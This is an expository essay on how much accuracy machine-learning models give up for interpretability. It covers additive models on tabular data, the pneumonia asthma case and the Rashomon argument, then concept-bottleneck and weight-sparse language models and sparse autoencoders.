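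For some tasks, nobody knows a short program that works. People can recognise a diseased patch of tissue without being able to define it in pixels, and neural networks recognise it far better than any known set of readable rules. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) puts fuzzy rules on top of a neural network to handle images of the digestive tract. One rule condition is that a patch resembles certain abnormal examples to a "high" degree, and the system can show what that means by displaying real tissue from its training images. This is more helpful than a condition about "feature 12", but the network still determines which patches count as similar, in a way nobody can read.

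A program may also exist but be too long to understand. The same paper cites a limit of about seven conditions, give or take two, for a rule that people can follow. FunSearch's programs are short partly because the search favours short ones, but a task that needs a lot of knowledge may not have a short program. A language model could probably write Cyc's 30 million assertions in a small fraction of the time it took people. One person spending five seconds on each would need more than 14 years of eight-hour days to read them, without considering how they interact. Another language model could summarise them, but readers would then rely on an opaque model's account of the rules.

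## What interpretability costs on tabular data

To measure how much accuracy a model loses by being readable, researchers can train a readable model and an opaque one on the same examples and compare their accuracy. They do this routinely with tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a named quantity, such as age or blood pressure. Neither model is written by hand, so any difference in accuracy comes mainly from the restrictions that keep one of them readable.

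### One curve per input

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so every extra year of age must change its score by the same amount. Real relationships seldom look like that. The risk that an offender will commit another crime, for example, falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model can follow this pattern because it replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

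Here b is a constant and each f is the curve for one input. If the outcome is yes or no, a standard formula turns the score into a probability. A person reads the model by looking at its graphs. Each graph shows one input in its own units, which avoids a problem with learned fuzzy rules, where a word such as "low" can lose its meaning.

A sum of single-input terms cannot express interactions between inputs, a limit it shares with the Combs method in fuzzy control. Designers therefore add a few terms that each depend on two inputs. A person can view each of these terms as a heat map.

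The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used program from Microsoft, builds such models by boosting, which means adding many small corrections. Suppose the task is to predict which pneumonia patients will die, and 11% of them do:

1. The program starts by giving every patient a risk of 11%. Its error is 0.89 for each patient who died and −0.11 for each one who survived.
2. It fits a tiny decision tree to these errors, using age alone. If older patients died more often, the tree raises their scores. The program adds only a small fraction of this correction.
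3. It recalculates the errors, does the same with the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. The small steps stop one input from taking all the credit for an effect that it shares with another.
4. It adds up all the trees that used age. Each depends on nothing but age, so together they form a single curve.
5. It looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors, and adds terms for the most useful ones.

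Programs such as XGBoost also add up many small trees, but each tree may combine several inputs. Nobody can separate the sum of these trees into one curve per input, so the model is opaque.

### The pneumonia case

Additive models became well known partly because of a medical project from the mid-1990s, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes and revisits. The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

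Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. On a second dataset the networks led by about 0.02. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

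The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma column, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network might then have classified them as not needing admission. The researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

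Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset and fitted an additive model to its 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They also tested the model on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
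| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs matched or beat the opaque models on both problems. The comparison did not include a new neural network. If networks kept their earlier lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, they would score about 0.86 on the pneumonia data, level with the additive model. The readable model therefore lost little or no accuracy, though there is no good evidence that it was more accurate than a network.

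The final pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each input and ten for pairs of inputs. Its age curve rose from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 at 85. Apart from any effect of the pair terms, an 85-year-old's odds of dying were therefore about 1.8 times those of a 45-year-old whose other inputs were the same. The model also contained the asthma pattern, which a doctor could now delete or redraw. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve exposed a quirk in the records, where 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero because whoever compiled the data had entered zero for a normal or unmeasured rate.

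AUC does not measure the value of finding such errors. The asthma patients in the test set had received the same special care as those in the training set, so correcting the asthma term would probably lower the model's score while making it safer. Some of the accuracy that an interpretable model loses on old records can therefore come from correcting a dangerous error.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, who made the case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), thinks that for many problems a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. This would be very hard to prove, so the rule would come close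 to banning opaque models for such decisions.

The opposite view goes back at least to 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity were in conflict. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the B applies to one method of building trees. Breiman's program, CART, chooses one question at a time and never checks whether a different set of questions would make a better tree overall. Computers can now search for small trees that are accurate as a whole, often within minutes. Rudin also thinks that linear models, Breiman's other example of simple models, were too simple, and that additive models predict much better while remaining readable.

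Rudin came to this view while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included dispatchers' notes and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped Rudin's team find faults in the data and refine the problem. This eventually made the predictions more accurate, a gain that would not have shown up in a comparison on a fixed dataset.

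### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Rudin's formal argument starts from an observation of Breiman's, that very different models often predict about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some class whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best:

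loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + ε

If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose each model is a formula with two weights, plotted as a point on a plane, and a formula is simple if both weights are whole numbers. The simple formulas then form a grid. If the Rashomon set is a disc of radius 0.1 at a random place on the plane, it has about a 3% chance of containing a grid point. At radius 0.4 the chance is about 50%, and at 0.71 or more it is 100%, because no point on the plane is farther than that from a grid point. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses a similar argument for more general classes of models to show that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists.

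*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why the set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that cases with identical inputs can turn out differently:

1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample of data to another. With 1,000 test cases, for example, an accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, but an accuracy of 80% has one of about 1.3.
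2. Complex models fit accidents of the sample and do worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models comes close to the best one. With so many good models to choose from, an even simpler one is likely to be among them.

The paper also proves, for one kind of linear model, that adding noise to the inputs directly increases the fraction of good models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that when the data are noisy, one Rashomon set can contain models ranging from simple to complex.

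The argument works only if simple models can closely approximate the complex ones, as the grid does when its points are close enough together. It also compares simple models only with the best model in the chosen class, so it does not apply to a better model of another kind.

Finding a simple model can also take much more computation. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a program that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method. The program's trees were smaller but slightly less accurate.

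### Readable models against each other

That benchmark tested nine readable methods for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no classification, on 216 datasets. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, an old method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that the researchers found no stable ranking. Large Rashomon sets could explain this overlap, since many different methods would then find good models.

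The ranking was clearer when the task was to predict numbers, with EBMs first and linear models last. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close to EBMs. But it fell behind as datasets grew, apparently because the program kept producing very short formulas even when there was enough data to support longer ones. For models this small, the accuracy given up for interpretability may therefore grow with the amount of data.

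The benchmark had no opaque models, so it can't show how much performance is lost overall by choosing a readable model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) includes a small comparison between readable and opaque models. On its classification datasets, the average AUC was 0.917 for four types of opaque model, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. The additive model closed half the gap between the linear and opaque models. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions, which their additive model left out, so adding pair terms might have recovered some of it. But 0.917 is an average over the four types, so the best opaque model on each dataset was probably further ahead.

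Their main experiment supports Rudin's preference for readable models over explaining opaque ones after training. They turned explanations of the opaque models into one curve per input, then summed the curves to make predictions. With SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs, this gave an AUC of 0.895, no better than the 0.900 from fitting an additive model directly. The opaque model is more accurate because it uses interactions between inputs, which this kind of explanation leaves out.

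### Against the best opaque models

TabArena, a public leaderboard, compares readable and opaque models on 51 datasets. It treats each test as a match that the model with the lower error wins, and converts the results into Elo points, the scale used for chess programs. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models, gives the ratings of 99 entries in November 2026. These are some of them:

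| Model | All datasets | Classification | Predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

The best EBM entry ranked 58th. It combines several tuned EBMs, so it is harder to read than a single one. A single tuned EBM scored 1,220 points.

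Comparing the EBM with CatBoost comes closest to isolating the effect of readability on accuracy. Both programs add up small trees and learn only from the given table, but CatBoost's trees can combine many inputs. The Elo ratings imply that CatBoost would beat the EBM in about 64% of matches in classification and 89% when predicting numbers. But Elo counts only wins, and a model can win often by tiny margins. The leaderboard also compares each model's error with that of the best entry on each dataset, chosen with hindsight. The best entry's error was on average 20.6% lower than the EBM's and 16.7% lower than CatBoost's, which suggests that the EBM's errors were only about 5% larger than CatBoost's.

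The gap between EBMs and the leaders is much wider. The leaders are tabular foundation models, neural networks already trained on a huge number of tables. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains how they work. A program generates random systems of causes and effects, produces an artificial table from each, and trains the network to fill in missing answers. Given a real table, the network uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the others in one pass, without further training. Some of these models have hundreds of millions of weights, and they do not produce a separate small model of the new table that a person could inspect.

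Their lead is recent. *TabArena* (2025) ranked a tuned neural network first, only 37 points ahead of LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. By November 2026 the top entry led LightGBM by 547 points. Going by its rating, Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM in about 98% of matches. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, cutting its error by the average 20.6% would raise the AUC to about 0.92.

This counts against Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems because they could not. The Rashomon argument still holds, because it does not cover models trained on millions of other tables. The gap is also a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost to readability, since the EBM had no such training. Still, someone who chooses a readable model today gives up more accuracy, relative to the best available model, than they would have in 2025. The loss is probably smallest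 on very noisy problems, where no model can do much better than a simple one.

In some fields, designers can reduce the accuracy lost to interpretability. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) describes a model that uses a separate small neural network to learn each input's curve and each term for a pair of inputs. Designers can also require a curve to be smooth, or to only rise or only fall. In most of the paper's tests, this model predicted insurance claims better than the alternatives, including opaque ones. Each network has only one or two inputs, so a graph can show everything it does even though its weights are unreadable.

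Another option is to keep most decisions readable and send the rest to an opaque model. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) does this by setting a penalty for each case sent to the opaque model. Suppose 100 loan applicants reach the same end point of a tree, where the tree would be wrong about 20 of them and the opaque model about 8. If the penalty is 0.05 per case, the total for using the opaque model is 8 + 5 = 13, which is less than 20, so the applicants are sent to it. If the penalty is 0.15, the total is 8 + 15 = 23, so the tree's own answer is used. The tree always shows which applicants are sent to the opaque model, but they tend to be the difficult cases, and they get no readable reason for the decision.

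### Pixels and words

These results don't show that readable models of images or text would be nearly as accurate as opaque ones. An additive model of photographs would have one curve per pixel. Each curve might be easy to read, but it would mean nothing, because the same pixel shows fur in one photograph and sky in the next. The model would also predict badly, because a cat's shape depends on how hundreds of pixels fit together, and moving the cat slightly changes most of the pixels. Adding terms for pairs of pixels would not help much, and even a small image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs. Words have meanings of their own, but these depend on the words around them. For example, "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence.

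Rudin instead points to the low noise in these problems. The pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a chair, so a good enough model can be right nearly every time. Few models come close to that accuracy, so the Rashomon set is small and unlikely to include a simple one.

This is convincing for images but less so for language models. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem, because the same opening can continue in many ways, yet simple models do far worse at it than large networks. The Rashomon argument also requires a simple model that can closely imitate the complex ones, and none is known for language.

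The additive models in medicine worked because their inputs already had meanings. Some of the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data came from chest X-rays, including whether a lung had collapsed or had fluid around it. Someone had looked at each image and recorded these findings by name before any algorithm used them. A readable model that started from the X-ray itself would have to automate that step, for example with a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes a network's prediction pass through named concepts.

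## What interpretability costs in language models

In a network with a concept bottleneck, one part scores an image on each concept in a fixed list, such as fluid around the lung. Another part predicts the outcome from those scores alone. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) trace the standard version to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues.

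Language is harder to handle with a list of concepts, because a text can be about anything and no list covers it all. Even so, Guide Labs and OpenAI have trained language models whose workings people can partly understand, with very different tradeoffs.

### Concept leakage

A concept score can carry information that its name does not describe, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose one part of a network scores "fluid around the lung" from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as fluid, and another part uses the concept scores to predict who will die. If the two parts are trained together, the first may learn to give 0.95 to patients with fluid who look very ill and 0.75 to patients with fluid who look fairly well. A doctor reads both scores as "fluid", but the second part can use the difference between them to predict who will die. The prediction then depends on how ill the patient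 looks, which is not one of the listed concepts.

One remedy is to train the predicting part on the true labels, which are always 0 or 1, so that it never learns to use the decimals. A strict bottleneck still loses any useful information the list leaves out, which often makes it less accurate. Some later designs therefore add a side channel that carries unnamed information past the concepts. This recovers accuracy, but the network may rely mostly on the side channel for its predictions.

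### How Steerling-8B splits a score

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion weights, a concept bottleneck and a side channel. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the release of its weights in February, so outsiders can test it, but the results below are the company's own. Madsen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Before training, a smaller model labels about 11 billion passages of text with concepts from a library of 33,732. These include topics, such as "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine", and features of style, such as a formal tone.
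2. An ordinary 32-layer network reads the text and produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each word piece that it has to predict.
3. The concept module uses those numbers to estimate how strongly each named concept is present. It does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model develops during training. Every concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers. The module adds up the lists of the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones, weighted by their strength.
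4. It subtracts this sum from the original numbers. What remains is the residual, which has no concepts attached.
5. The output step gives every possible word piece a score. It only multiplies and adds, so each score splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and the residual.

The labels show whether a passage contains a concept, but not where. Training therefore combines the model's estimates for each word piece into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For a passage of three word pieces with estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the result would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.78. Training then moves this probability towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it does not.

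The final score for the word "risk" might split like this:

| Part | Strength | Effect on "risk" at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Investing" (named) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| "Danger" (named) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Residual | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 5.2 |

Setting "danger" to zero at this stage lowers the score by exactly 1.0. In a real example, a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to a passage of the answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but "Small Number Representations" was also near the top.

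### How much of the model people can read

The split is exact for any choice of concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. So an exact split isn't evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest, or that they account for much of what the model does.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. This includes both named and unnamed concepts, so the named share could be much smaller. In the table above, concepts account for 94% of the score, but named concepts account for only 42%. An unnamed concept is easier to study than an ordinary network's internal numbers because its effect on each word is known, but someone still has to work out what it means.

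The names are fairly accurate. A language model rated how well each name fits the words that its concept makes more likely, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A 3 means that many of the words are off topic, and a 4 means that most of them fit. The researchers also showed people lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names. People found a recognisable concept in 55% of the ratings and judged the list incoherent in 17%.

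Concept names can easily stop fitting, as an experiment on smaller models shows. In some runs, the researchers kept replacing the model's own concept scores with the true labels about half the time, which discourages leakage. In others, they phased the labels out. Both kinds of model predicted text equally well, but the names were rated about 3.7 with the labels and only about 2.6 without them. Checking only the model's accuracy would have missed the problem, as it would in a fuzzy controller whose curve for "low" has drifted. Guide Labs kept the labels for most of Steerling's training and phased them out at the end, and the rating did not fall.

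The researchers also tested whether the concepts control what the model writes. They added a concept's numbers to the network's internal state and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2, once for expressing the concept and once for the quality of the writing. After training for this purpose, Steerling scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Before that training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59. Changing the concept directly therefore expressed it more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was worse.

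Even perfect concept names would explain only the last step. A user can see that the concept "danger" raised the score for the word "risk", but not how 32 ordinary network layers computed that "danger" was relevant. MYCIN's users could type HOW to trace a conclusion back one rule at a time. Steerling can estimate which words in the prompt mattered, but it has no readable steps between those words and the concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

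### Testing the claim of a fixed cost

Ismail and colleagues called the cost of the concept module a "fixed tax" in 2025. The technical report of June 2026 has the more detailed test. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module, using two kinds of network. One kind predicts the next word piece, as most language models do. The other is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in blanks, and Steerling is of this kind. For each compute budget, the researchers found the model size with the lowest loss. They then estimated the exponent b in loss = a × C^(−b), where C is compute:

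| Kind of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next word piece | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows, so the exponents moved in the interpretable models' favour. To see why this matters, suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 3.00 and an interpretable model with the same compute has a loss of 3.10. Both then get 1,000 times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.060, the ordinary model's loss falls to 1.98. The result for the interpretable model depends on its exponent:

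| Interpretable model's exponent | Its loss after the increase | Compute needed to match the ordinary model, before | Compute needed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 2.19 | 1.9 times | 7.7 times |
| 0.060 | 2.05 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.070 | 1.91 | 1.6 times | 0.6 times |

The top row shows the growing penalty that pessimists expect, and the middle row shows a fixed one. Even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute to close. In this example, a gap of only 0.10 takes 60–90% more compute.

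The measured exponents fit the bottom row, where the interpretable model eventually overtakes the ordinary one. This is probably too good to be true, and Madsen and colleagues do not believe it either. The concept library has the same number of entries in every model, so it takes up a larger share of the small ones. The module accounts for about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, compared with about 4% in Steerling. The small interpretable models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

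Steerling's loss supports this explanation. The simple formula, fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts, predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible formula, in which loss levels off at a minimum, predicted 2.61, which is much closer but still too low. This comparison tests only whether small interpretable models can be used to predict the loss of a large one, so it doesn't show how an ordinary model of the same size would have done.

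The comparison's narrow range of compute is a bigger weakness. The listed budgets go from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, although Madsen and colleagues describe the runs as covering three orders of magnitude. Budgets for the two groups overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling used 760 times the largest compute budget for ordinary models. The results are good evidence against a steeply growing penalty for interpretability at small scale, but a slowly growing one could still appear at larger scales.

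Readability did not get worse with scale. In larger models, named and unnamed concepts overlapped less, the names fitted better, and the residual's share shrank. On most of these measures, Steerling came close to the predictions from small models, although its residual was somewhat larger than predicted.

This comparison leaves out the compute used to label the text. The labelling model has 0.6 billion weights and processed about 1.5 trillion word pieces, which took roughly 2% of Steerling's training compute. Guide Labs also chose a diffusion model partly because the blanks make it easier to measure how much each word in the prompt matters. The comparison leaves out anything lost through that choice, because it only covers diffusion models with and without concepts.

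The performance penalty also depends on the residual. In a test with models of about 1.5 billion weights, the researchers removed it, so everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. Loss was higher throughout training, and the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing scores 25%, fell from about 36% to 31%. The researchers kept the residual, partly because they did not know how the penalty would change at larger scale.

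Other results from Guide Labs make the residual look less important. The earlier design by Ismail and colleagues had no residual, but its benchmark scores nearly matched those of ordinary models. Guide Labs also found that deleting the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The residual may matter more during training than afterwards. Still, the evidence that the current design has a small fixed penalty applies to a model whose residual lets information bypass its concepts.

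### Steerling against other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six openly available models of similar size. The compute column shows how many times Steerling's training compute each model used, and the scores are average percentages:

| Model | Compute | Five general tests | Two maths tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
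| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 70.4 | 35.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |

The six others average 57.8. Steerling scores about 10% lower but used less compute. Guide Labs also says that Steerling beats the models trained with similar amounts of compute. It does beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but only because of the maths tests. A final stage of training, with extra maths and code, had raised its score on one of these tests from 14% to 44%. LLaDA used about as much compute as those two models and scored ten points higher than Steerling. It is also the closest match to Steerling because both are diffusion models.

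That gap may have causes other than the concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that they had hidden too many words from the model late in its main training run, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The main run also included little maths or code. The benchmarks show that a language model with a concept bottleneck can be useful, but these other factors make them a poor measure of how much the bottleneck itself lowers performance. The matched pairs of small models are a better measure.

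### Setting most weights to zero

Steerling is cheap partly because the network before its concept module is an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable. In ordinary networks, a single unit often takes part in many unrelated calculations. If each unit has only a few connections, the network has less room to mix them. The researchers trained transformers on Python code as follows:

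1. They started with an ordinary network, in which all the weights could be non-zero.
2. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every part of the network and set the others to zero.
3. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. The sparsest models ended up with about 1 non-zero weight in 1,000.

They also allowed only about a quarter of the units to be active at once.

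To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 small tests, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each test, a program looked for the smallest circuit, or group of connected units, that could still perform the task. It switched off the other units by fixing each at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

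The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In an early layer, one unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model produces. When the researchers switched off the circuits and left the rest of the model alone, performance on the tests collapsed.

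Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If two opening brackets each give a signal of 1, the average is 0.1 after 20 word pieces but only 0.01 after 200. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

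This is a deeper understanding than Steerling offers, or than experts got from reading FunSearch's bin-packing code, because the researchers could predict when the method would fail. But these were among the easiest cases. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of work. The units in the bracket circuit also had hundreds of other connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would have been hard to find without a test designed for it.

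### The frontier between capability and interpretability

Gao and colleagues measured capability by the model's loss and interpretability by the average number of connections in its circuits. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the loss worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, so the trade-off between capability and interpretability becomes less severe as models grow. A larger model has more possible positions for those weights, so training can find better ones.

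Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny number for a language model. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Some units in the circuits for harder tasks still had several functions. The researchers also think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

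The larger obstacle is compute. Standard hardware multiplies by zero as slowly as by any other number, so a block of a million weights takes about a million multiplications even if only 1,000 of them are nonzero. Many units also become inactive during training. These inefficiencies are much of the reason Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary ones. Better software could reduce this, but they do not expect such models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary networks. Their estimate is a single broad range, so it does not show whether the extra compute needed grows with scale.

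The researchers suggest using sparse models mainly for research. A sparse model as capable as GPT-3, for example, might contain circuits that also occur in frontier models. They have also linked a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a readable unit in the sparse model changes the ordinary model's output.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. The paper adds that the zeros are trivial to interpret, so counting them raises the share of explained weights without making the model easier to understand. It also notes that one weight in an ordinary network can play different roles in different circuits. An explanation that fits a weight in one kind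 of text may therefore fail in another.

### An earlier attempt at clearer units

In 2022, Anthropic tried to make individual units easier to interpret with softmax linear units. This design multiplies each unit's value by a share between 0 and 1, and the units with the highest values in a layer get most of the total share. In a layer with only two units, values of 3 and 1 would get shares of 0.88 and 0.12 and become 2.64 and 0.12. A feature spread thinly over many units would nearly vanish, so the design favors giving each important feature its own unit during training.

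More units did become easy to interpret. But a later step rescales the values, which can make a weak signal strong again and let it affect the answer. Some features may therefore have become harder to find. Steerling's residual poses a similar risk, although Guide Labs at least measures how much passes through it.

### Other designs

Gao, Meng and colleagues sort interpretable language models into five families. Steerling belongs with the models that use named concepts, and OpenAI's belong with those that limit the number of active connections. The other families make the mathematical functions readable, separate different kinds of meaning, or divide the network into specialised parts. These are some of the designs they cover:

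| Design | What people can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack language models | Several fixed meanings for each word, which the model weights by context and adds up | Meanings may not combine by simple addition |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | A curve for each connection | Slow and unstable to train, and often less accurate than ordinary networks as they grow |
| Mixtures of many small experts | Which small parts of the network processed each word piece | Training can overload some experts and leave others unused |
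| Codebook features | Which entries from a learned list of patterns are active | Researchers have tested them only on fairly small models and a few tasks |

Some of these parts can be inspected but are still hard to understand. In the later layers of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, the curves apply to unnamed quantities that the network has computed, rather than to familiar ones such as age. Most mixtures of experts divide the work to keep every expert in use, not to give each one a recognisable subject.

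Gao, Meng and colleagues are optimistic that interpretable models can perform well, but they note that researchers have tested most designs only at small or moderate scale and that the field has no agreed measure of interpretability. Guide Labs reports the share of a score that passes through concepts, while OpenAI counts the connections in a circuit. Without a common measure, nobody can say how much of the difference in overhead between the two designs arises because OpenAI's is more readable and how much because it is less efficient.

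## Reading ordinary models after training

Guide Labs and OpenAI built unusual networks so that people could read parts of them. Most interpretability researchers instead study ordinary networks after training and try to work out what the parts do. If their methods work well enough, few developers will accept even a small penalty for a readable design. Otherwise, anyone who needs to know how a model reaches its answers will have a stronger reason to accept one.

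Researchers can read an ordinary language model's internal numbers and, with many models now, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In 2026 they got better at reading the numbers, but there were signs that the written reasoning was becoming less informative.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly gave up on reading networks one unit, or neuron, at a time because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example, a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

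The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent five concepts. The two neurons' values define a point on a plane, and each concept gets its own direction on that plane, 72° from the next. The network's reading for a concept is how far the point lies in that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. A later layer that ignores readings below 0.5 correctly identifies the first concept as the only one present.

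But if the first and third concepts are both present, each reads only 0.19, while the second, which lies between them, reads 0.62 although it is absent. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. It also means that neither neuron has a meaning of its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing:

1. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record its internal numbers at one layer.
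2. The autoencoder converts each list of numbers into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero.
3. Each feature has its own direction. The autoencoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strength, to rebuild the original numbers.
4. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt numbers while keeping few features active.
5. People or language models name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

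In the example above, a perfect autoencoder would find the five concepts. In practice, each direction is only a candidate, as *Methodological disaster zone* puts it. Training rewards the autoencoder for copying accurately with few active features, but this doesn't guarantee that the network itself uses those features.

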